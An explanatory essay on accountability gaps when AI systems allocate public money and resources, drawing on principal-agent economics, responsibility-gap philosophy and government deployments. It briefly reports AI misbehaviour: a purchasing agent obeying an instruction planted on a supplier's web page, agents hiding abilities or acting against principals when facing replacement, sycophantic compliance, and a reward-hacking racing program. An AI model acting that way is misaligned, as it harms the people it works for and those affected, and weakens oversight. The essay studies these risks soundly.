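# Accountability gaps when AI systems allocate budgets, prices and resources

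## Who decides and who answers: the basic terms

Governments and companies now let software decide who gets money, goods, services or time, and at what price. Each such choice is an allocation decision. When a human official makes a bad one, other people can question the official, overturn the decision, and fine, dismiss or shame the official. Nobody can fine, dismiss or shame a program. There is an accountability gap when a decision causes harm and there is no one whom others can both question and sanction for it.

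A hypothetical city has a €4 million fund for urgent home repairs and far more applications than it can pay for. The council decides that the homes in the worst condition should come first, with some preference for elderly and disabled residents. The housing department buys a program from a software company. The program scores every application and pays out from the highest score down until the fund is empty. A retired couple with a leaking roof learn by letter that their score was too low to receive funding.

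The council here is the principal, the body on whose behalf someone else decides. The program is the delegate, the person or machine that decides for the principal. Economists call the delegate an "agent", but "AI agent" has a narrower meaning: software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as ordering, paying or pricing. The council's resolution is the mandate, which sets the task, the aims and the limits. If a delegate's decisions move away from the mandate over the years without anyone having chosen to change it, that is called mandate drift. The software company is the developer. The housing department is the deployer, since it puts the system to use on real applications. A caseworker there may hold an override, the power to replace the program's decision in a particular case. The couple are the affected persons. They pay city taxes and vote in city elections, but they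 had no part in setting the mandate and cannot instruct the program.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions, and proposed a narrow definition. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. It need not be the actor's principal. For example, a minister can be accountable to a court that did not appoint them. Answerability is the part of accountability that consists of giving reasons and facing questions.

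The definition excludes many practices that people call accountability. Publishing data does not qualify, because no particular body has to examine it. Public consultation does not qualify either, because it takes place before a decision is made, while accountability comes afterward. Scholars disagree about whether the forum must be able to punish. Bovens holds that being held to account differs from volunteering information because it carries the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them. These can include a fine, a resignation, humiliation on television, or the forum's veto of the decision itself. Someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament then pressures the minister.

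The couple's complaint can fail at any of these points, beginning with the actor. Bovens has people and organisations in mind, and the program is neither, so the housing department must take its place as the actor. The department will do so only if it regards the refusal as its own conduct. If it replies that the system decided, and the company replies that it only supplied a tool, nobody is left to answer the complaint.

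Accountability also requires a forum, a body with a duty to consider the couple's case. Suppose the city has an appeals panel, but its rules date from the days of caseworkers and give it power only over "decisions of officers". No officer made the decision about the couple's roof, so the panel has no power to review it. Publishing the program's entire code online wouldn't help the couple, because it wouldn't oblige anyone to consider their case.

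If the panel takes the case anyway, the duty to explain falls on a caseworker who can see that the couple scored 61 against a cutoff of 64, but not why. The program might produce a fluent explanation, but that helps only if it describes what actually determined the score. The panel has similar trouble getting its questions answered. If a member asks whether the score would have differed had the surveyor visited in winter, only an engineer at the company could say, and the panel has no power to summon her.

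The couple need a standard to judge the decision against, but the mandate is vague where they need it to be precise. The council never voted on how much a leaking roof should count against a broken boiler, so somebody at the company picked a number. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, treats this as the central problem of public-sector AI. His *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026) describes an "oversight fallacy", in which officials review the visible outcomes, while the trade-offs that produced them were already in the design. He too uses an imaginary city, where no single decision is clearly wrong but public money still shifts towards the neighbourhoods that were already doing well. The example makes the mechanism clear but cannot show how common it is.

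The last issue is consequences. The city can switch the program off, which may protect next year's applicants but punishes no one. The caseworker followed procedure, and the company may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. The fund is empty, so even a panel that sides with the couple must find new money or take back someone else's repair.

### Accountability, blame, liability and control

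Three other ideas are closely related to accountability. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Control is the power to decide or change the outcome. In a well-run office one person may have all four, but they can easily be split among different people.

The council can question and dismiss a new head of housing over refusals that predate her and that nobody can now reverse, so she has only accountability. A tester at the company spotted the fault and kept quiet out of indifference. He had no say over the product, so he bears only moral responsibility, as long as nobody learns what he knew. An insurer that must pay the couple's claim under the city's policy has only liability. The program has only control, because its score decides the outcome but it cannot deserve blame, owe money or lose a job.

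### The dispute over a responsibility gap

Philosophers have mostly debated the second of these ideas, moral responsibility. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that no one is to blame for some of the harms that learning machines cause.

1. Justice permits us to hold people responsible only for what they control. Control requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives.
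2. With an ordinary machine, somebody normally has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible while it runs to specification and the manufacturer when it does not. If a candle in normal use burns down a house, the person who lit it is at fault; if the candle explodes, the maker is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works. Its makers cannot read what it has learned from the connections of a neural network, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors in order to improve.
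4. Human supervision cannot always make up the loss. The machine may have better information than its supervisor, or act too fast, or serve a place where no expert is available.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because fixed programs cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed for a growing class of machine actions. He imagines a self-adjusting lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making the executive miss a business meeting and causing considerable financial damage. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay because the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic.

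The weak point is the step from "could not predict this error" to "had no control". Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. In another, he says that statistical knowledge of a machine's performance is no use in assigning responsibility because it does not rule out error. That is hard to accept for allocation decisions. A city that knows three in a hundred of its refusals will be wrong cannot foresee that the couple's will be one of them, but it chose to accept that error rate.

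Daniel Tigard (2020) goes further and denies that there is any gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he criticises both the pessimists who would halt the use of AI and the optimists who offer to bridge the gap, because both assume that technology has opened one. He argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. We can attribute an act to someone's character, demand reasons, or blame or penalise someone, and when one of these responses does not apply, another may. Nobody in the city wished the couple harm, for example, but the head of housing still owes reasons for buying the program, and the council may fairly blame her if she never tested it. The question is still open. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts those who have replied to Matthias into people who doubt the gap, people who accept it without much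 concern, and people who think it matters.

The couple could agree with everything Tigard says and still have no way to hold anyone to account. He is concerned with who may rightly be blamed or asked for reasons. Accountability in Bovens's sense is an arrangement that somebody has to set up, with a forum, a duty to appear before it and a possible penalty. Everyone in the city might agree that the head of housing is to blame, but if no forum can summon her, the accountability gap remains. Conversely, even if Matthias were right, the council could still name an official who must answer for whatever the program does, much as ministers answer for departments whose daily work they never see. That official may then be penalized for something she could not have prevented.

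### Blame in the wrong place, and blame nowhere

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas blaming the nearest human operator protects the system's reputation.

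Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor, even though its report also described systemic problems. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she criticizes the coverage for overlooking the designers of the control room, the managers who had put up with a clogged pipe for weeks, and lax regulators. She finds a similar pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people.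 Her close readings of these famous disasters show that the pattern occurs, but not how often.

In the repair-fund case, the caseworker is the obvious person to hold accountable. She can override the system, but suppose she has two hundred files a day. Her name is on the letter that a newspaper would see if it took up the couple's story.

The opposite outcome is that nobody is answerable for the decision. Dan Davies, an investment bank analyst and author, calls this an accountability sink in his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). The passage that Nehrlich (2024) quotes in *Eric Nehrlich's LinkedIn post archive* describes a mechanism that breaks the communication between the decision-maker and "the decided-upon". A rule book or a target can do this as well as a computer can. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* recounts Davies's example of a target at Fox News, where no one seems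 to have decided to lie about voting machines, but staff understood that audience figures came before everything, and the false stories followed. In a later post, *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies writes that managers build some sinks for self-protection, while others result from making decisions on an industrial scale.

Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", under which people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This is too strong as a description, since politicians lose office over things they could not have changed. It works better as advice to the system's designers. A person who must answer for the program's refusals should have the power to reverse them. Otherwise she is a crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions she could not change.

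### What governments are handing over

The United Arab Emirates has the boldest current plan. On 23 April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of government sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", in the words of the state news agency WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid reveals new UAE government framework to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026), published the same day, quotes him as saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". In May the Cabinet told every ministry and federal entity to form a team under its own minister or head, and left those teams to set their own targets and indicators, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026).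 The strategy that the Cabinet approved in November uses milder language, "models supported by Agentic AI", as WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the lender Reem Finance, judges the 50% target achievable if it means AI-assisted services, but sees trust, governance and accountability as obstacles to full autonomy in complex areas. It is therefore unclear how much the agents will decide. The UAE's ministers do have someone to answer to, but the April announcement tied their performance to how quickly and how well they adopt the technology, so a minister could be rated highly even if the agents turned away people with good claims.

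Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, called the plan reckless in a commentary for Project Syndicate. They cited older scandals: Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued welfare recipients for unlawful debts, the algorithms that cut home care in Arkansas and Idaho, and the Dutch childcare-benefit affair. They describe the Dutch system as self-learning, but the others used fixed rules. Robodebt spread a year's income evenly over fortnights, and the Arkansas and Idaho programs applied formulas that people had settled in advance. Much of the record on automated allocation involves similar rules, which a clerk could have worked through on paper.

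Such cases still count as evidence about AI. Matthias holds that whoever writes a program line by line controls it and is responsible for its errors, since anyone can inspect the rules and correct them. Even on his account, then, a fixed formula leaves no responsibility gap. If affected people still could not get an explanation, a hearing or a remedy, the machine's capacity to learn cannot have been the cause. The cause must lie in the separation between those who wrote the rule, those who applied it and those who bore the result, and using an AI agent does not by itself reduce that separation. An AI agent also adds a difficulty, because its developer trained it on examples and cannot inspect its rules in the same way. Fixed formulas are a poor guide to this difficulty because they do not adapt to the people they deal with or find new ways to meet a target. Evidence on those points has to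 come from systems that do.

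## Economic models of a delegate with nothing to lose

Economists use the term moral hazard for the problem that arises when one person decides and another bears the result. The delegate takes less care than the principal would like, because the principal cannot see how much care the delegate takes and the loss falls mostly on others. For example, a householder with full insurance has less reason to lock the door.

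In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the cost of relying on a delegate into three parts. The principal pays for monitoring, and the delegate pays for bonding, meaning guarantees or restrictions that limit what it can do. The third part, the residual loss, is the value lost because the delegate still decides differently from how the principal would have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) restates these three parts for software. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) works out when a principal who cannot observe effort should base pay on more than the final result.

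Simple algebra shows the basic mechanism. Suppose a caseworker puts in effort e and produces a result x = e + noise, where noise is luck that averages zero. She receives a + bx, a fixed wage a plus a share b of the result. The fatigue and lost time from her effort are equivalent to losing e²/2 in pay, so each extra unit of effort is harder than the last.

1. Her expected pay is a + be, because the noise averages out.
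2. After subtracting the cost of effort, she is left with a + be − e²/2.
3. One more unit of effort earns her b and costs her e. She therefore keeps adding effort until e = b.

The fixed wage does not appear in the solution, so raising it does not change her effort. If b = 1, she works as hard as she would on her own project, and if b = 0, she makes no effort. Most people do some work without a bonus, so e is best read as effort beyond what she would make anyway.

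The principal could set b at 1, but then the caseworker would bear all the risk. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the best share as 1/(1 + rσ²) for this cost of effort, where r is the caseworker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. If rσ² = 1, the best share is one half. She then makes half the ideal effort, and the two parties together gain 0.25 instead of the 0.5 they could gain if the principal could observe her effort. The missing effort and the risk she bears each account for half of that loss.

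There are two ways round this, and both need a delegate with something to lose. The principal can sell the project to the delegate for a fixed fee and let it keep everything the project earns. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that this works only if the delegate is indifferent to risk and rich enough to pay. The principal can also set a very lenient standard and threaten a very harsh penalty for missing it. James Mirrlees proved that, under certain assumptions, this comes as close as one likes to the ideal, because a disastrous result is strong evidence that the delegate slacked. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, and it requires penalties of unlimited severity. A judgment-proof delegate cannot buy the project and cannot be penalised heavily enough.

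In these models, a principal who has set the pay correctly already knows how hard the delegate will work, so a bad result tells her nothing new about its effort. She cuts the pay anyway, because without the cut the delegate would have had no reason to work. This complicates Dan Davies's proposed law that people can be accountable only for what they can change. Holmström argues that a delegate's pay should depend on anything that gives information about its conduct, which can include things outside its control. For example, the city's head of housing cannot influence how other cities run the same program, but their rate of wrong refusals helps to separate her own carelessness from faults in the software.

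### When the principal can measure only one task

Most jobs have several parts, and some are easier to measure than others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, started from a dispute about paying teachers by test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in their teaching and focus on what the tests covered. The one-task model cannot capture the opponents' worry because it has no second task for teachers to neglect.

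A home-care service makes a good worked example. A case manager sets clients' weekly hours. She can work on savings (s), which the city measures perfectly, or on the adequacy of care (q), which it cannot measure. The city pays her b for each unit of savings. She cares about her clients, so a unit of adequacy is worth 0.6 to her without any payment. Her overall payoff is

bs + 0.6q − (s² + q²)/2 − sq/2.

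The last term makes the two kinds of work compete, since time spent on one makes the other more tiring. One more unit of work on savings earns her b and costs s + q/2. One more unit on adequacy is worth 0.6 and costs q + s/2. She chooses s and q so that the gain from one more unit equals its cost for both kinds of work, which gives s = (b − 0.3)/0.75 and q = (0.6 − b/2)/0.75 for rewards between 0.3 and 1.2. The final column assumes that the city values adequacy three times as highly as savings.

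| Reward for savings (b) | Work on savings (s) | Work on adequacy (q) | Value to the city (s + 3q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The city's accounts record only savings, so they look better in every row while the service gets worse. Nobody has cheated, and the case manager's total effort rises with the reward.

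Each step down the table adds 0.4 units of savings work and removes 0.2 units of adequacy, so, ignoring effort, the city loses if it values adequacy more than twice as highly as savings. Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best reward also accounts for effort. If the city values savings and adequacy equally, the formula gives a reward of 0.5, half of what a unit of savings is worth, even though the city measures savings without error. If the city values adequacy twice as highly as savings, the best reward is zero.

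Holmström and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be best. In their example, a home-remodelling contractor's attention to detail is essential but impossible to measure, while the homeowner can easily see whether he finishes on time. Any bonus for punctuality makes him focus entirely on the deadline. Without a bonus he still does some work, because people do not dislike all work. He does not mind how he divides his time within that amount of work, so he is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks.

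The model fits some real cases. Firms in the electronic components industry tended to use their own sales staff, rather than independent representatives on commission, when they found it hard to measure each person's sales. Holmström also applies the model to Wells Fargo, which tracked its branch managers' sales daily and kept raising the targets. Some managers opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and damaged its reputation. These are explanations after the fact, though, and a scandal chosen because it fits the theory is weak evidence of how often such scandals happen.

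### What carries over to AI

An AI agent earns no wage and does not get tired, so the step that produced e = b does not apply to it. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the residual loss still remains, even if the software has no interests that conflict with the principal's. They trace it to an incomplete statement of the aim, information that reaches the software but not the principal, and actions that the principal cannot see.

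Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, give the fullest account of the incomplete aim. They compare an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its possible actions during training, to a contract. A complete contract would state what each side owes in every possible situation. Nobody writes one, because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting costs money, and courts cannot enforce terms that depend on facts they cannot verify. Designers of reward functions face much the same limits. When OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, the program circled a group of targets collecting points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should ask which incomplete reward does the least damage.

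The multitask model is part of the answer. A seemingly single task often includes several. For example, fetching coffee also means not hurting anyone in the break room. If a designer can score speed easily but considerate driving only poorly, weakening the reward for speed may be better than letting it outweigh everything else.

A third party can create the problem of unequal information. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that may reorder supplies up to a value limit per order. One supplier's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's offers as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. No order exceeds the limit. A human clerk who misread the page would probably have made only one bad purchase.

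Holmström met a version of this in his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. The company had built a large planning model to advise managers on investment, and it sent him round the factories to collect the data. The model had no interests of its own, but the factory staff who supplied its inputs knew it would influence how the company divided its funds, and they wanted to know which numbers would get their own plants the money. He came to doubt the data and advised the company to give up the project.

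Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, explain why the principal also struggles to see what an AI agent has done. The agent works from a limited span of text that its supervisor may never have read. Its learned rules are also hard to read, as Matthias noted of neural networks, and it often composes its explanations after acting. Monitoring, the first of Jensen and Meckling's three costs, is therefore expensive even though a computer can record every keystroke.

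### Is a delegate without interests safer?

There is a serious case that software makes a good delegate. It does not steal funds, favour relatives or leave work early, and it needs no compensation for risk. Like the contractor on a fixed wage, it has no preference about how to divide its time, so it follows instructions. The trouble in the home-care example began because the city had to pay for effort but could pay only for savings. The city would not need to offer any reward to a delegate that works without one.

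The argument works as long as the principal can specify what it wants. Suppose the city replaces the case manager with a program that has one unit of effort to divide and is told to maximise measured savings. The program puts the whole unit into savings. The human did that only when the reward reached 1.2, because she cared about her clients and found single-minded cost-cutting tiring. Her motives made up for part of what the city had left out of the contract. Lowering the reward would not change the program's behaviour, because the choice that maximises savings also maximises a tenth of savings. The city has to either restrict what the program may choose or change the relative weights on savings and adequacy, which is difficult when it cannot measure adequacy.

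An AI agent that takes instructions in ordinary language is a more favourable case. The city can tell it that adequacy matters three times as much as savings, and the agent may act accordingly. But the city cannot measure adequacy, so it will have trouble checking whether the agent did.

A person with something to lose also has reason to respect norms that her contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room, which knocks over a vase in its path. A person paid per box would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention it. She knows that a court or an employer would treat avoiding it as part of the deal, and that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Their robot is a simple learner trained on a single reward, whereas a current language model has been trained on a great deal of text about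 vases and would probably avoid this one. Its training has given it the person's knowledge of the norm, but the threat of a penalty still gives it no reason to follow the norm when its instructions conflict with it.

Someone with a career to protect may also refuse a bad order. Harush Aradhyamath (2026), in *Opacity, Sycophancy, and the AI Governance Gap*, argues that agency theory has prepared organisations for the wrong danger. Developers train many models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a model may go along with a mistaken instruction where a human subordinate would object. The official who gave the instruction then accepts the output without checking it. The paper is a short conceptual argument with no data, but it identifies a real drawback of indifference, which is that a delegate willing to carry out any mandate will also carry out a bad one.

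The premise that AI has no interests is open to dispute. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that an AI inherits goals from several sources and that some of these goals conflict. An agent may pursue one at the user's expense, or hide its abilities to avoid the user's task. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises an online shopping experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which a model's earlier training could override the preference of the user it was shopping for. Rauba and colleagues argue that AI agents can also acquire goals that nobody gave them, and cite simulations in which models facing replacement acted against their principals. Simulations built to create a conflict show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often an agent that pays out housing grants would behave this way.

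A more ordinary conflict of interest can arise when the delegate pays for the computing. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models a delegate that chooses a language model and then decides how many tokens to buy. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and suppliers commonly charge by the token. The delegate pays for the tokens itself and receives a share of the value. The principal sees the quality of the answer, but not which model the delegate chose or how many tokens it bought. Quality rises with the number of tokens, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling.

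Below a certain share, which Sreenivas and Larson call τ, the delegate buys no tokens. Above it, quality is M(1 − τ/share), where M is the ceiling on quality, and the principal keeps the most by offering a share equal to the square root of τ. If the ceiling is 90 and τ is 0.04, the best share is 0.2, which yields a quality of 72, and the principal keeps four-fifths of that, or 57.6. Quality could reach 86.4, but only if the principal gave the delegate everything. With two models available, the delegate may also stay with the cheaper one until its share passes a further threshold. Although the machine does not tire, it supplies nothing to a principal who offers it no stake, just as the caseworker did. In tests with six pairs of openly available models, on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, simple trial-and-error programs played both principal and delegate and settled on contracts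 close to the predicted ones.

If a supplier charges by the token instead, it earns more from long-winded answers and can still save money by secretly using a weaker model.

The same reasoning applies to the people who choose, supply and supervise the program. The head of housing decides how thoroughly to test it before it goes live and how many refusals to check each month. That work takes time and budget, and the council sees little of it. If nothing happens to her when the program wrongly refuses people, her share b is zero and, by the same algebra, so is any checking beyond what she would do out of conscience. The objection therefore holds for theft and idleness inside the program, but not for the effort of the people responsible for it, whom a penalty can still influence.

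### How much discretion to grant

A principal cannot pay a program to behave, so it has to choose how much to let the program decide. Holmström and Milgrom observed that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", and that organisations rely on constraints where performance is hard to assess.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in a 1997 model that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out in practice, which depends on information. A caseworker who can override a program's refusals but handles two hundred files a day has formal authority over each refusal. The program has the real authority because she seldom knows enough to disagree with its decision.

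In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can gain by staying ignorant, because her ignorance makes her promise not to interfere credible. A human delegate who expects a well-informed boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate a case. This reason for staying ignorant largely disappears with software, which will examine the thousandth file just as it did the first if someone pays for the computing. When a city uses a program, giving the caseworker more information therefore takes staff time but need not reduce how much the program investigates.

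Formal authority can be divided. João Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, separates the power to revoke an agent's mandate from the power to shut the agent down. A customer may be able to revoke the mandate while the supplier running the software controls the shutdown.

The simplest constraint is a cap. Suppose a delegate awards grants from a fund. The right amount for each applicant is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the delegate can see it. The delegate always wants to give b more than the right amount, where b now stands for its bias rather than a share of pay. The principal's loss is the square of the error, so large mistakes count disproportionately.

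1. Without delegation, the principal gives everybody 0.5, the average. The expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.
2. With free discretion, every applicant gets b too much and the loss is b². If b = 0.3, that is 0.09, slightly worse than not delegating. (This lets the delegate go above 1. A ceiling at 1 would reduce the loss to 0.072.)
3. Now set a cap c. Applicants who should get less than c − b still receive b too much. Everyone else receives exactly c.
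4. The first group contributes b²(c − b) to the expected loss. The second contributes (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3.
5. Raising the cap slightly changes the total at the rate b² − (1 − c)². This is zero when c = 1 − b, so that is the best cap, provided b is no more than 1/2.
6. Putting c = 1 − b back into the total gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3. With b = 0.3 the cap is 0.7 and the loss is 0.09 − 0.036 = 0.054.

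The reason lies with the applicants who hit the cap. With a cap of 0.7, they are the people whose right amount lies between 0.4 and 1, and those amounts average exactly 0.7. The principal can't tell these applicants apart, so the best it can do is give them all the average. A higher cap would overpay them on average, and a lower one would underpay them.

| Bias (b) | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with free discretion | Loss without delegation |
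|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A delegate with very little bias should have almost complete freedom, so the cap hardly matters. At a bias of 0.5, the principal no longer benefits from the delegate's knowledge and may as well decide alone. The cap helps most between these two cases, where the delegate knows something useful but leans too far in one direction.

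The cap lowers the principal's average loss, but it also shifts part of the error onto the applicants in greatest need. With a bias of 0.3, the 40% of applicants with the smallest claims still get too much, while the 30% with the largest get too little. A person who needs the full amount receives 0.7.

A program told to save money tends to award too little rather than too much. If it always gives 0.3 too little, a cap is useless, and the same calculation in reverse gives a minimum award of 0.3. Budget holders tend to think of caps first because overspending is the error that affects them. The minimum matters more to people whose care a formula has cut.

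Setting the best cap also requires knowing the delegate's bias. Suppose the city believes the bias is 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but the bias is really 0.3, or drifts up to 0.3 over the years. The loss is 0.063, which is more than the 0.054 under the best cap but less than the loss under full discretion or no discretion. If the city instead overestimates the bias, the cap can be worse than having no cap. A cap of 0.7 on a delegate whose bias is only 0.1 produces a loss of 0.015, 50% more than with no cap.

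A principal can also limit how many decisions go through unreviewed. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a formula in which the expected cost per decision is c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa). Here a is the share of decisions that go unreviewed, c is the cost of reviewing one, and h is the basic harm from an unreviewed one. The factor β allows for errors that spread, such as the purchasing agent's forty orders. The share that minimizes the expected cost is (c − h)/(2βh), when this is between 0 and 1. With β = 1.5, a review cost of €10 and a harm of €3, the city should let 78% of decisions through unreviewed. At a harm of €8 the share falls to 8%, and above €10 the city should review everything. If errors did not spread, the best policy would switch from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything once the harm passed €10.

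Discretion also usually passes through several delegates. *New development* (2026), an article on AI agents in government, distinguishes officials who delegate to AI, senior officials who delegate to juniors working with AI, and governments that delegate development to private firms. It argues that drift can occur in each relationship. Darapaneni and colleagues estimate roughly how much of the principal's intention is lost along a chain of AI agents. If 3% is lost at each handover, five handovers lose 14% and ten lose 26%. The calculation assumes that nobody notices and corrects a mistake along the way.

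### What the models can and cannot show

These models are good at showing that a bad outcome can occur without anyone acting in bad faith. The case manager who neglects adequacy works hard and is fond of her clients, and the program that does the same has followed its instructions. The models also show that bonuses, fees and penalties depend on a delegate that can gain or lose, while caps, floors and reviews do not depend on this.

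These models don't show how large any of the effects are in practice. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the numbers in their cost formula. Sreenivas and Larson did fit theirs to real language models, but on test questions with correct answers, so the principal could see quality directly. There is no answer key for how many hours of care a disabled person should have. The capped-delegation example also assumes that the principal knows the exact size and direction of the bias, which is often what a city most needs to find out.

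The models also omit the people affected by the delegate's decisions. They have just a principal and a delegate, so the couple with the leaking roof count only as far as the council cares about them. If the council wants nothing but a balanced budget, a program that refuses every application is a perfectly faithful delegate. Analyzing harm to people outside the contract requires a model that includes liability.

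Holmström's basic model also leaves out answerability. The principal doesn't need to question the delegate, because she can predict what the delegate will do from the contract she wrote, so consequences are the only part of accountability left. Real councils do not know what they have bought, and a hearing is useful in good part because it can show them what the mandate left out. Holmström used his small factory models at Ahlstrom in a similar way. He took each program's "optimal" plan to the factory, explained how the program had reached it, and used the conversation to find out what his model was missing.

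## Evidence from funds, lenders, agencies and central banks

Legislatures, savers and donors delegated money and power to people long before anyone could delegate them to software. Researchers have measured how far some of these delegates strayed from their mandates, and governments have tried several ways to keep them from doing so. The delegates were all human, so a finding may not apply to AI systems if the mechanism behind it depends on human motives.

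### Drift in full view

In the simplest models of moral hazard, the principal cannot see what the delegate does. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast (1987) made a similar point about government. Elected officials have limited resources for monitoring agencies, so an agency may not comply with their wishes. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), they considered a harder problem, in which an agency can depart from its mandate even when everyone can see it doing so, because the principal is a group whose members must agree before they can correct anything.

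Suppose a two-chamber legislature creates a national fund for home repairs. Chamber A wants rural homes to get a share of 0.2, and chamber B wants 0.6. They compromise on 0.3, but the law only tells the agency to give rural homes "a fair share". The agency's staff want 0.8. Everyone dislikes an outcome in proportion to its distance from the share they want, and a new law needs the consent of both chambers.

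| Share the agency chooses | Distance from A's wish (0.2) | Distance from B's wish (0.6) | Shares that both chambers would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Between 0.5 and 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Between 0.4 and 0.8 |

If the agency chooses a share of 0.8, the chambers can agree on a bill that lowers it. If the agency chooses 0.6, Chamber B has the share it wants and will block any correction. The agency therefore chooses 0.6, twice the share in the compromise. Chamber A can hold hearings and complain, but it cannot pass a law alone.

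Better monitoring would make no difference, because nobody is hiding anything. The agency's freedom comes from the distance between the two chambers' preferred positions. If both had wanted 0.3, they would have reversed any other choice. This problem is separate from the lack of effort in Holmström's models, since the staff may be working very hard. The example leaves out that real legislatures can also cut an agency's budget and that real agencies do not know exactly where each chamber stands.

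The chambers may be unable to agree on a correction later, so they have a reason to settle the agency's procedures in advance. McCubbins and colleagues describe structure and process as an agreement among legislators and the president that limits how each can act opportunistically afterwards. Their opening case is the Clean Air Act. Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency few procedural requirements in 1970, but in 1977 it required the agency to keep a more elaborate written record and to state its intentions and the bases for its decisions more clearly. The case shows that legislators cared about procedure, but a legislator who simply wanted fair rulemaking could have voted for the same changes.

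Procedures also move some of the work of enforcement away from politicians. The three explain that constituents and courts bear part of the cost, in a passage from the 1987 article reproduced on Wikisum, an archive of students' notes. In the repair-fund example, a city that loses money to rural areas could sue, and a judge who read the record of the compromise could restore the 0.3 share.

Whether that would deter the agency depends on what happens to it when it loses. At 0.6 the agency is 0.2 away from its ideal, and at 0.3 it is 0.5 away. If it chooses 0.6 and a court reverses half of such choices, its expected distance is 0.35. This is better than the 0.5 it would get by obeying, so it will try. Suppose a defeat also brings a penalty k, measured in the same units, such as a humiliating hearing for the agency's head. The expected loss becomes 0.35 + 0.5k, and obedience is better once k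 exceeds 0.3. If courts reverse nine choices in ten, a penalty of about 0.03 is enough. Review without a penalty corrects some decisions but gives the agency no reason to stop making them.

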